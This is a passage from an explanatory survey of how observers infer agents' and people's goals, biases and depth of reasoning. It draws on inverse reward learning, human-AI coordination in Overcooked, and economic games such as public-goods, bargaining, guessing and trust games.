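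The inferred rewards reproduced the agents' behaviour well but misrepresented their goals. Wu and colleagues added up the differences between how often each rewarded event occurred in the original missions and in simulations with the inferred rewards. For the Explorer, the total was between 1.3 and 3.1, compared with 2.3 for new simulations with the true reward and 14.8 for the opposite reward. Yet the inferred weight on answering calls ranged from 0.01 to 0.62, probably because the Medic calls from places with victims to evacuate, so both motives lead the Explorer to the same square.

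The error would matter to anyone who wanted to help the Medic. Under the true reward, the Medic waits about nine times per mission and evacuates about three times, so waiting contributes 9 × 0.03 = 0.27 to its total reward and evacuating contributes 3 × 0.63 = 1.89. With the inferred weights in the last column, the same counts give 2.34 for waiting and 0.84 for evacuating. If the mission changed so that the Medic could evacuate victims alone, an assistant relying on the inferred weights would see little reason to prefer that to standing still. Wu and colleagues say that the weights still show which features matter most. This is true of evacuating, but waiting only looks important because the Medic has to wait for the Explorer.

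A badly wrong model of the teammate was easier to detect. When the observer assumed that each agent believed its teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the inferred weights did not settle within 30 rounds of adjustment. In another test, the agents actually had to discover each other's goals during the mission, and the observer reproduced their behaviour about as well as before. Unlike the hunters and cooks, these agents were therefore limited by mistaken beliefs about a teammate's goals, but the observer did not have to infer how far ahead they planned.

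An agent might also change how much it cares about others according to what it infers about them. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, apply this kind of inference to the evolution of cooperation. To see why it could help, suppose that cooperative partners cooperate 90% of the time and selfish ones 50%, and that both are equally common. If a partner cooperates four times and then defects, a player who copies the partner's last move will retaliate. A player who uses Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the partner is cooperative from 0.91 to only 0.68, and may forgive the defection. This works for random slips, but a cooperative partner who regularly misreads the game and defects by mistake would still look selfish.

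### When the partner is a person

Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The agent then learns to expect a partner with the same skill and habits as its own. In a narrow ring-shaped kitchen, for example, two copies might learn to always walk clockwise. A person who walks the other way would block the agent's path, and the agent would not have practised dealing with this.

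Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this problem in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward. Carroll and colleagues argued for using data on how people play, so that an agent does not have to assume its partner plays optimally.

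Later work suggests that agents also need practice with a variety of partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four kinds of trained agent in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only one agent, CoMeDi, scored significantly higher than the average of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045), though the group was small and the result only narrowly significant. People followed several conventions, and CoMeDi did well because it had learned more than one of them and could cope with departures from them. An unexpected move therefore may not show an unusual goal or a mistake, since walking anticlockwise works just as well if both players do it. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) still uses Carroll and colleagues' original five kitchens to train agents.

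*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu et al., 2023) represents people's biases by giving the simulated partner a reward function that differs from the game's score and is hidden from the agent. In the paper's example, a person dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. An agent trained by an earlier method ignored this and added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. A better partner would notice the preference and fetch tomatoes.

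A hidden reward correctly describes someone who dislikes onions, but it can also fit the behaviour of someone who has made a mistake. Suppose that onion soup earns 20 points and tomato soup 15, and that a woman makes tomato soup 90% of the time. At a softmax temperature of 1, a hidden reward of 7.2 for tomato soup reproduces this behaviour, because 15 + 7.2 − 20 = 2.2 ≈ ln 9. She may like tomatoes that much, but she may also not have noticed the onions, or be following a routine from a kitchen that had none.

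| Why she uses tomatoes | Onion soup rises to 30 points | Someone points out the onions | Useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers them | She switches to onions | No change | Fetch tomatoes |
| She has not noticed the onions | No change | She switches to onions | Show her the onions |
| She is following an old routine | No change at first | She may or may not switch | Remind her that this kitchen is different |

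If the points stay the same and nobody says anything, the hidden reward predicts her behaviour equally well in all three cases. That may be enough for a partner who only needs to avoid ruining her soup, and Yu and colleagues' method is meant for cooperating with unfamiliar people. But someone who used the hidden reward to decide what to do for her would misread her goal in the second and third cases. The prediction would also fail once onion soup was worth 30 points. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer can always reinterpret a bias as a preference, so the good fit is not evidence that she has the preference.

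### Proposals that are hard to evaluate

Assistants that suggest changes to a person's code or writing face a similar ambiguity. She may reject a change because she dislikes it, or because she cannot tell whether it is any good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the second possibility as a cost that grows with the size of the change:

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(gain − ρ × d²) / τ))

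The gain is how much better the new version is for the user, d is its distance from the current version, and ρ is her evaluation cost. The main tests use the squared distance, because a moderately larger change can be much harder to check. When ρ = 0, the model is the ordinary Boltzmann model.

Suppose a rewrite of a woman's draft is three steps away, each step is worth 1 to her, ρ is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. She gains 3 from the rewrite, but evaluating it subtracts 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so she accepts it only 18% of the time. Two other users, who can evaluate any rewrite, would accept it equally often. One would lose 0.5 with every step. The other likes each step in itself but increasingly dislikes moving away from her original draft. The assistant can distinguish the three users by offering one step at a time. The table gives the chance that each user accepts a step, assuming she accepted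 the earlier ones.

| User | Whole rewrite | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds large changes hard to evaluate | 18% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Dislikes the changes | 18% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Dislikes moving far from her draft | 18% | 62% | 38% | 18% |

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about a user's evaluation cost is one she will probably reject. The cost hardly affects her response to a tiny change, and she rejects a huge change almost regardless of the exact cost. In the example, a change of about three steps is the most informative. Her response to it carries about three times as much information about ρ as her response to a two-step change, which she would accept half the time. An assistant that chooses its next proposal only to maximize the chance of acceptance will therefore miss useful evidence.

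Zhu and colleagues tested an assistant that looks two proposals ahead and considers how each possible response would change its beliefs about the user. The simulated user starts at one end of a two-step corridor, which leads to four branches of four steps each. She wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant doesn't know which one and has five proposals to get her there. In the setting with a high evaluation cost (ρ = 0.3), her goal is worth 9.5, but a direct jump of six steps has an evaluation cost of 10.8. She would accept that jump 21% of the time. If the assistant instead proposed two jumps of three steps, she would accept the first 69% of the time and the second 96%.

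| Assistant | Reached the user's goal |
|---|---|
| Ignores the evaluation cost | 0% |
| Infers the cost but plans one proposal ahead | 21.5% |
| Plans two ahead and anticipates what it will learn | 51.5% |
| Plans two ahead without anticipating what it will learn | 76.5% |
| Knows the user's goal, cost and temperature | 99% |

Planning further ahead clearly helped, but anticipating what the responses would reveal made the assistant worse in this task. Zhu and colleagues explain that proposals on the branches produce informative responses anyway, so an assistant can learn from them without planning to. At lower evaluation costs, the proposed assistant did no better than the stronger of two assistants that planned only one proposal ahead. In a second task, designed to make the assistant test the user's preference before committing to a goal, anticipating what responses would reveal raised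 the success rate from 55.5% to 81.5%.

The simulated users all followed the assistant's own model of how people respond, and the assistant had the correct measure of a change's size. Zhu and colleagues note that in real code, the difficulty of checking a change may depend on how the parts of the program rely on each other. The model also cannot distinguish a user who finds large changes hard to evaluate from one who understands them perfectly but dislikes abrupt change, because both would accept the same proposals with the same probabilities. Small steps would suit both users, but a clear summary of a large rewrite would help only the first.

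## Experiments on people playing games

The programmers of those simulated users knew why each one rejected a change because they had set each user's evaluation cost. Experimenters can't look up a real player's reasons. A player who departs from selfish, perfect play may care about the other players, may not have thought far enough ahead, or may expect the others to make mistakes. Experimenters try to separate these explanations by changing the game so that one no longer applies, then measuring how much of the behaviour remains. However, a change meant to remove one explanation often affects another.

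### Kindness or confusion

Economists often study giving with the public-goods game. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of five and gave each of them 60 tokens per round. Players earned one cent for each token they kept, while each token they put into a common pool earned every member of the group, including the contributor, half a cent. Contributing a token therefore cost a player half a cent and earned the other four members two cents in total. A selfish player who understands this contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

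In repeated public goods games, people usually contribute about half their tokens at first and 15 to 25% by the tenth round. Some of this may be kindness, but because contributions can't go below zero, a selfish player who means to contribute nothing can only err by giving too much, which also looks like kindness. A player who picked a number at random would contribute half her tokens on average.

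Andreoni removed the motive for kindness by paying one set of players according to how their earnings ranked within their group. The top earner in each group of five received 95 cents for the round, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents. Contributing nothing was still the way to come first, but contributions could no longer raise the group's total pay, because the five payments always added up to $4. Another set of players learned their rank but received their normal earnings. Each condition had 40 players, who changed groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

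| Condition | Contributed in round 1 | Contributed in round 10 | Average contribution | Players who contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pay | 56% | 27% | 44% | 28% |
| Normal pay, rank shown | 46% | 9% | 23% | 43% |
| Paid by rank | 33% | 5% | 13% | 75% |

Andreoni measured the share of players who contributed, rather than the number of tokens they gave. Some players still contributed when paid by rank, and he attributed this to confusion. More players contributed when they saw their rank but received normal pay, and he attributed the increase to kindness. The difference between players who saw their rank and those who did not could reflect either. On average, kindness accounted for 43% of the contributors under normal pay, confusion for 33%, and 23% were unclear. Andreoni summarized this as about half kindness and half confusion.

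Counting tokens gives a less definite answer. By the same subtraction, 28% of the tokens came from confusion and 23% from kindness, while 48% could have come from either. Showing players their rank was enough on its own to halve contributions. It may have made the incentives clearer or made people think about winning instead of helping.

Confusion accounted for 81% of the contributors in the first round but 14% in the last. The share due to kindness rose from 31% to 60% by the fifth round, then fluctuated between 28% and 57%. Andreoni suggests that many players learned that contributing cost them money, tried to cooperate anyway, and gave up when others did not join in. If so, contributions fell partly because players were disappointed, and an observer who attributed the whole decline to learning would underestimate how kind the players were at the start.

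The design probably overestimates confusion. Paying players by rank makes the game harder to follow, and the design counts any player who is still generous as confused. One man who was paid by rank contributed nothing for the first half of the game, then gave away all his tokens to "give others a chance".

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) removed the beneficiaries instead of changing the pay. In the experiment, 20 people played in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. The computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and each player saw the computers' total before deciding. People contributed 52.8% of their tokens to groups of people and 28.6% to groups of computers. If confusion is the same in both conditions, it accounts for 28.6 / 52.8, or 54%, of the contributions to groups of people.

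Contributions to computers fell from 46% to 14% over ten rounds, while those to people fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban conclude that a fall in confusion can explain the whole decline. They measure the social part of giving by subtracting contributions to computers from contributions to people, which, taken literally, means that it rose from 16 percentage points to 37. That would fit Andreoni's finding that kindness replaced confusion in the early rounds, but not the drop he found later. There were only five groups of people, and each stayed together for all ten rounds, which may have encouraged them to keep cooperating.

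### People who cooperate with computers

Many experimenters use the strategy method, in which they ask each player how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Someone who contributes more when the others do is called a conditional cooperator, and researchers have usually taken this pattern as a sign that she cares about fairness. Pessimism about the others can't explain her answers, because she gives one for each possible average, but confusion still could.

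*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found that people divided into the same types when they played with computers as when they played with people. Players' behaviour in the two settings was correlated, and those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. Passing the usual quiz about the rules did not guarantee that a player understood the game.

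A larger study, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), had 845 people answer the questions twice, once for a group of people and once for a group of computers. Before the computer version, they had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with the computer only.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
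| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Players who never contributed | 10% | 17% |

A player who understood the game and cared about fairness would cooperate conditionally with people and contribute nothing to computers. Only 7% of the players did this, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both. By Houser and Kurzban's subtraction, about 12% of the contributions in games with people would be socially motivated, compared with 46% in their own experiment.

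The form may explain part of the gap, because a list of 21 questions about what the others contribute suggests that the answer should depend on it. The researchers tested a related influence by filling in the answers beforehand. When every box already contained the full contribution, only one of 64 players changed them all to zero when playing with computers. But when every box contained zero, 70% of players still contributed something, so the form influenced people but doesn't fully explain why they gave.

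Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave players more training and came to the opposite conclusion in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Players contributed significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of types also differed. The researchers concluded that social preferences play a crucial role when people play with other people, and suggested that contributions to computers may come mainly from social norms.

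Two replies questioned whether the training had worked. Wang, Li and colleagues had asked players how much to contribute to maximise their own earnings if the others contributed 30, and at most 4% answered incorrectly. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of the trained players in the second experiment answered incorrectly when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. A player could answer the first question correctly and still believe that contributing more will lead the others to contribute more in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that no comparison group received the usual, shorter training, so the experiments cannot show that the extra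 training reduced confusion.

*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) reports better evidence against confusion, from an experiment that did include a comparison group. The experimenters told some players which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on how much they contributed. If most contributions came from players who thought that contributing was profitable, the information should have reduced contributions, unless the players ignored it or did not take it in.

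Researchers also disagree about why contributions fall over time. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared the declines in 237 published games and found them consistent with confused players learning from their earnings. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one where players had little information, and found that simple learning could not produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

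The computer experiments show that contributing to a group is weak evidence of concern for its members. Estimates of the proportion of kindness range from about an eighth to two thirds, depending on how the experimenter questions and trains the players and counts the results, so the experiments do not establish a fixed proportion.

### A computer as a social partner

All these comparisons assume that people have no social motivation to give to a computer. If people carry their social habits over to machines, subtracting what they give to a computer removes some social motivation along with the confusion. One experiment that the 2022 study cites found that people who agreed they had acted "as if they were playing with humans" contributed more to computers. This result is ambiguous, because a confused player who thinks the best contribution depends on the rest of the group would also treat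 human and computer groups alike.

The 2022 study contains two replies. First, its players only read dry instructions, and they saw no faces or robots and exchanged no messages, so little in the experiment would prompt a social response. Second, if people cooperate with computers out of misplaced habit, they could equally do so with strangers in a one-off game. A person's contribution to strangers would then come from a script, as described in earlier sections, which she follows without considering whether it serves her goals in this game. An observer could not infer from it that she prefers equal outcomes.

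Fosgaard and Wengström report an earlier finding that gives more direct evidence. Players gave less to computers when the instructions described contributions as donations instead of investments. This favours confusion as the explanation, since people who had mistaken the contribution for a profitable investment would give less once it was called a donation, whereas the new name would give people who treated the computers as social partners little reason to do so. However, the word "donation" might also remind players that a computer has no use for the money.

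Players may also be thinking about the experimenter. Houser and Kurzban mention that a player could contribute to save the experimenter money, or to avoid looking greedy to researchers who can see her choices. She would then understand the game but have a social motive that the design was supposed to remove. An experimenter could test this by promising to destroy any money the players do not claim, and by recording their choices anonymously. A player who still contributes under those conditions, and who can explain why it costs her money, is hard to describe as either kind or confused.

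### Bargaining with a player who never errs

A selfish player needs to predict the other player in bargaining, unlike in a public-goods game, because her best offer depends on what the other side will accept. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, studied a game in which two players have up to three rounds to divide a sum of money that shrinks whenever they fail to agree.

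Suppose the sum is $5 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third, and the first player makes the offers in rounds one and three. If they reach the third round, she can keep practically all of the $1.25, since a refusal leaves both with nothing. In the second round, her opponent must therefore offer her $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. So in the first round she needs to offer him only $1.25, and keeps $3.75. Reasoning from the last round to the first in this way is called backward induction.

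People offered $2.11 on average. They might have wanted to be fair, failed to reason back from the end, or expected a human opponent to turn down $1.25. Johnson and colleagues had some players bargain with computer "robots" that they knew would play perfectly, and taught some of them backward induction. An earlier version of the paper gives the average offers:

| Opponent and training | Average offer |
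|---|---|
| Another person, no instruction | $2.11 |
| Robot, no instruction | $1.84 |
| Robot, after instruction | $1.22 |
| Prediction for selfish, perfect players | $1.25 |

Replacing the person with a robot lowered the offer by 27 cents, and instruction lowered it by another 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most of the departure from perfect play came from limited computation and some from fairness. Models that combine perfect reasoning with a taste for fairness cannot explain the offers to robots, because they predict that players will offer a robot $1.25 without instruction.

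The 27 cents measures more than fairness, however. Nobody needs to treat the robot fairly, but it is also certain to accept $1.25, which a person might reject. A selfish woman who reasons perfectly would offer a person more than a robot if she expected him to be offended or to misjudge the later rounds. Suppose she thinks that he is certain to accept $2.11 but would reject $1.25 half the time, and that a rejection would leave her with $1.25. Offering $2.11 gives her $2.89, while offering $1.25 gives her 0.5 × 3.75 + 0.5 × 1.25 = $2.50 on average, so she makes the generous offer purely for money. Something like this may have happened when Johnson and colleagues paired trained players with untrained ones. The trained players had quickly learned backward induction, yet offers settled halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11, at about $1.68.

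To check how people were reasoning, the experimenters recorded which amounts each player looked at on the screen, in what order and for how long. Someone who uses backward induction has to look at the amount in the last round, and should do so early. Trained players looked at the amounts in the right order and for long enough, but untrained players did not. These records provide evidence about the planner beyond the offers themselves. They are most useful for ruling out kinds of reasoning, since a player who has not looked at the third amount cannot have reasoned from it, but one who has looked may have ignored it. The observer also has to assume that players think about the amounts they look at. Armstrong and Mindermann say that such assumptions about an agent's inner workings cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

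The experimenters changed the sums and the partners from one game to the next, so players may not have learned from experience, as Crawford's *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* explains. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of failure where experience and larger prizes might have helped, in more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. In the part they studied, contestants take turns to spin a wheel, and backward induction gives the best strategy. Kindness is unlikely to explain the failure, because the contestants are competing for a place in the final.

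### Counting steps of reasoning

Measuring how far people reason about each other requires a game in which every extra step of reasoning leads to a different choice. The guessing game from the first section, where the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, meets this requirement. Its single fixed prize also leaves little room for kindness to influence choices.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the economist Rosemarie Nagel had groups of students play the guessing game for four rounds. First-round choices averaged about 37 when the target was two thirds of the average, and about 27 when it was half. These averages imply winning numbers of 24.5 and 13.5, so a level-2 player, who would have named 22.2 and 12.5, would have come close in both games. Many choices clustered near the numbers for one or two steps of reasoning, and choices fell towards zero over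 the later rounds.

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Camerer, Ho and Chong assumed that the number of steps varies across people according to a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = exp(−m) × mᵏ ÷ k!

Here m is the average number of steps, and a value of about 1.5 fitted data from many games. A player who takes k steps knows the relative proportions of players who take fewer steps, but overlooks everyone who takes as many as she does or more. A level-k player, by contrast, believes that everyone else is exactly one level below. With m = 1.5 and a target of two thirds of the average, the two models predict the following choices:

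| Steps | Share of players | Choice in the cognitive hierarchy | Choice in the level-k model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Random, average 50 | Random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to choose 33.3. She therefore expects an average of 40 and names 26.7.

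The number of steps an observer infers thus depends on what the observer thinks the player believes. A player who names 23 has taken two steps in the level-k model but four in the cognitive hierarchy. The observer also learns less about deep reasoners in the cognitive hierarchy, because the third step lowers the choice by only 2.8 and the fourth by 1.1, compared with 7.4 and 4.9 in the level-k model, and further steps would hardly change it. The choice levels off because the player is responding correctly to opponents who mostly reason very little, not because of any limit on her own reasoning.

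### Whose limit is it?

A choice of 33.3 may therefore reflect how far a player can think or how far she expects others to think. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta separated the two in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016). In their model, a person takes another step of reasoning only if it is worth the mental effort to her, so her depth of reasoning depends on the stakes. Her choice then depends on her own depth and on how deeply she thinks her opponent has reasoned.

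They tested this with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive what they ask for. Asking for exactly one token less than the other player earns a large bonus, and asking for the same number earns a smaller one. If you expect your opponent to ask for 20, you should ask for 19, but if you expect 19, you should ask for 18, and so on down to 11. Some players were told that their opponent studied mathematics or science, and others that their opponent studied the humanities. In other versions, players were told how their opponent had been classified by a test score instead. The experimenters also varied the size of the larger bonus.

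As the model predicted, players tended to act as if they reasoned further when the bonus was larger and when they faced opponents they thought more sophisticated. A fixed level for each person cannot explain this. Suppose a woman asks for 18 against a humanities student and 16 against a mathematician. Her limit cannot be 18, because she went two steps further when she thought it would earn her more. An observer who saw only the first game would classify her as a level-2 player and expect her to lose to the mathematician.

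If she asks for 18 against both, she may have reached her own limit, or she may not believe the label. Alaoui, Penta and Katharina Janezic returned to this problem in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (2020), with designs intended to separate a player's own limit from her beliefs. In some of their treatments, a large fraction of players were constrained by their own limit. A significant fraction also took account of their opponents' incentives to think. Both explanations of low depth are therefore true of some people, and the same person may be constrained by her beliefs in an easy game and by her own limit in a hard one.

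Changing a player's opponent can help an observer infer her depth of reasoning, just as changing the payoffs helped reveal altruism in the giving game. Each change helps only if something else stays the same. A higher bonus, for example, gives both players more reason to think, so a player who asks for a lower number may have reasoned further herself or may only expect her opponent to have done so. To find out which, the experimenter can raise her bonus while pairing her with a choice that her opponent made for a small bonus.

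### Following an opponent's reasoning

The experiments so far measured depth of reasoning from a few separate choices. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, inferred it move by move, from people who were also inferring how deeply their partner reasoned. Six people each played 40 rounds of a hunting game in a maze, with a computer as their partner. A rabbit stayed still and earned 10 points for whoever caught it. The stag moved away, and both hunters had to close in on it together to earn 20 points each. Players lost a point for every move, so chasing the stag with a partner who would not help wasted points.

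In the model, a first-order hunter ignores the other hunter's goals. A second-order hunter plans by assuming the other is first-order, a third-order hunter assumes the other is second-order, and so on. The first-order hunter sees little value in the stag because she expects her partner to wander rather than help. Higher-order hunters expect help and go for the stag more readily. One computer partner behaved like a first-order hunter and usually took the rabbit. The other used a fifth-order strategy and pursued the stag even when it was close to a rabbit.

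Yoshida and colleagues compared a model of a player who keeps the same order throughout with a model of one who adapts to her partner. After each move, the adaptive player uses Bayes' rule to estimate the partner's order, then plays one order higher, up to a limit set by the most sophisticated partner she can imagine. The second model explained people's moves better, and the best estimate of the limit was 5. In their example, the player correctly worked out both partners' strategies and played one order above each.

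The figure of 5 is less informative than it looks. No computer partner went beyond the fifth order, so a player who could imagine a tenth-order partner had no chance to show it. In a simpler simulated hunt, strategies from the fourth order upwards were nearly identical. Yoshida and colleagues also pooled the moves of all six players, so the estimate does not describe any one of them. They fixed the temperature at 1, although the players' best-fitting temperatures were between 0.56 and 0.67, but they report that this made little difference to the inferred strategy.

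A larger problem, which they note at the end of their abstract, is that changing what a player wants can produce exactly the same behaviour as making her more sophisticated. A hunter who does not think about her partner's reasoning at all will also go for the stag if she enjoys it when both of them do well, so her choice can be explained by kindness instead of depth of reasoning.

Comparing how people played with the two computers partly rules this out. A hunter with fixed, generous preferences should behave the same way towards both, but the participants adapted to each. However, people's generosity often depends on how others treat them, as with the conditional cooperators. A hunter who likes partners who cooperate, and stops caring about those who don't, would also chase the stag with one computer and rabbits with the other. To distinguish her from a selfish strategist, the experimenter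 could let her help the cooperative partner in a way that earns her nothing, which the strategist would have no reason to do.

### Fairness, foresight and mentalising at once

Researchers can use the same choices in the trust game to estimate both how much players care about fairness and how they reason. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives $20 and sends some of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) models players who differ in how much they dislike unequal outcomes, how many levels of "what I think you think" they consider, and how many rounds ahead they plan. The model is an interactive POMDP, a framework from Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. Solving it exactly would take too much computation, so the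 method samples possible continuations of the game.

A single investment is not enough to tell these characteristics apart. Suppose an investor sends $5 in an early round and expects nothing back at once. She and the trustee then have $15 each. If she had kept everything, she would be $20 ahead of the trustee. Let α be the amount her utility falls for each dollar she is ahead. Keeping everything is then worth 20 − 20α to her and sending $5 is worth 15, so she prefers to send it if α is above 0.25.

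A selfish investor might send the same $5 to win the trustee's confidence. Suppose she expects it to bring her an extra $2 in each later round. If she plans two rounds ahead, she expects to gain $4 and keeps the $5, but if she plans three rounds ahead, she expects to gain $6 and sends it. An investor who mildly dislikes inequality doesn't need to plan for as many rounds. With α = 0.1, having less of a lead over the trustee is worth $2 to her, so sending the $5 costs her $3 overall, and planning two rounds ahead is enough (ignoring inequality in the later rounds). Both investors expect the extra $2 only if they think the trustee will draw some conclusion from their generosity. An investor who doesn't consider the trustee's reasoning would expect nothing extra and would need to dislike inequality more to send the $5.

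| Investor | Early round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly dislikes inequality (α above 0.25) | Sends $5 | Sends $5 |
| Mildly dislikes it (α = 0.1), plans two rounds ahead | Sends $5 | Sends nothing |
| Selfish, plans three rounds ahead | Sends $5 | Sends nothing |
| Selfish, plans two rounds ahead | Sends nothing | Sends nothing |

Planning has no value in the last round, so the observer can use that round to identify a strong dislike of inequality, but not to tell the second investor from the third. The observer needs a round with exactly two left to play to distinguish those two. The selfish investor would stop sending money there because she can foresee only $4, while the one who dislikes inequality would continue.

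Tests on simulated investors can show which of these characteristics the method confuses. Confusing foresight with fairness would matter most here, because the method could still predict the investments well.

*Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (2018) used such estimates to study participants in the Abecedarian Project, an American trial of intensive early education. In its version of the model, each player plans only a limited number of rounds ahead and assumes that her partner reasons one level less deeply than she does. The study reports that participants who had received the education planned further ahead in the trust game. If the estimates of planning actually reflect an expectation that partners will be kind, the education may have affected how much people trust others instead. A game with the same delays but no partner could help distinguish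 these explanations.

### When the noise depends on the game

Most of the methods in this section take a parameter from one game and apply it to another, such as the amount of confusion, the depth of reasoning or the temperature. Small experiments provide little evidence of how reliable this is. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), by Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths, tested it on more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated games. Each game was a two-player payoff table that the players had not seen before.

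A neural network trained on these choices predicted people's behaviour better than the leading theories did. The researchers then altered the network so that they could interpret its parts, and found that people's ability to choose the best response and to reason about the other player depended strongly on the game. People did worse at both when the payoff table was more complex. An observer therefore cannot measure a person's temperature or depth of reasoning in one game and assume it will be the same in the next.

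An observer who assumes a fixed temperature can then mistake the effect of difficulty for kindness. Suppose keeping some money is worth 2 more to a selfish woman than giving it away, and an observer has found in a simple game that her temperature is 1. In an equally simple game, she gives the money away 12% of the time. If a more complicated payoff table raises her temperature to 2, she gives it away 27% of the time. The observer, still assuming a temperature of 1, infers that keeping the money is worth only 1 more to her than giving it away, and attributes the missing 1 to concern for her partner.

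The same problem affects the test that Haile and colleagues derived from invariance, the assumption that errors follow the same distribution in every game. If a player gives more often after only her partner's payoff has changed, the test rejects the hypothesis that she is selfish. But the change may also have made the payoff table harder to read. For example, replacing her partner's payoff of 10 with 9.37 hardly affects how much he gains, but it could affect how carefully she compares the options.

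To address this, an observer can estimate how temperature rises with complexity in games where the player's goals are not in doubt, such as choices between sums of money that affect nobody else. The observer then applies that relationship, unchanged, to games where kindness is possible. If the temperature could instead vary freely from game to game, it could account for whatever her preferences failed to explain. This method still assumes that complexity affects her the same way when another person is involved. The robot in Johnson and colleagues' bargaining game could help to test that assumption.

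## Experiments on how people judge others' mistakes

The players in those games also had to judge one another, but the experimenters mostly studied the players' own actions. In other experiments, participants only watch an agent, usually one whose goal the experimenter has chosen, and say what they think it wants. Researchers can compare these answers with a model's output to see whether the model describes how people judge, and with the agent's real goal to see whether people judge correctly. A model that makes the same errors as people can do well on the first comparison even when people do badly on the second.

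### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people allow for three kinds of mistake when they infer a goal. Their model extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search, in which an agent may settle on a bad plan because its search budget runs out. They added mistaken goals, where the agent briefly confuses its goal with a similar one, as when someone trying to spell "pear" spells "paer". They also added slips, where the agent plans well but carries out the wrong action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

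An observer can often tell a slip from a bad plan by how long the error lasts. In Alanqary and colleagues' example, someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for her keys may only have slipped, but someone who walks all the way to the bus stop probably failed to plan. In the best-fitting version of their full model, the agent slips on 5% of its steps. If each false step is a slip, one makes a path about 20 times less likely and five in a row about 3 million times less likely, whereas a single failure to plan can explain all five.

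The first experiment used Doors, Keys and Gems, a maze game in which each key opens only one door. Twenty people watched 16 animated paths. Some paths were efficient. In others, the agent took a few false steps, went back for a key, or used up its keys and could no longer reach its gem. At each pause, viewers selected the gem or gems they judged most likely to be the agent's goal. In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words that the viewers knew in advance, and 32 people each watched 10 of 16 animations. Alanqary and colleagues analysed 18 viewers from the first experiment and 27 from the second, after excluding those who failed comprehension questions or earned too few points for accuracy.

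The full model's inferences correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87 (±0.04) for the gems and 0.86 (±0.02) for the words. Overall, it did better than the Boltzmann model and versions of the full model with one kind of mistake removed, but the advantage depended on which mistake the viewers saw.

| Mistake in the animation | Gems | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken goal | Not included | Full model fitted best |
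| Bad plan | Full model fitted best | Some simpler models fitted slightly better |
| Slip | Boltzmann model and the version without planning limits fitted slightly better | Some simpler models fitted slightly better |

A model that allows only for slips probably has an advantage when the agent has only slipped, because the full model also assigns some probability to explanations that do not apply. The bad plans in the word game took only one or two moves to undo, so the Boltzmann model could treat them as noise. The model that left out slips did much worse on the gem paths with slips and was the worst model overall in the word game.

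### A goal out of reach

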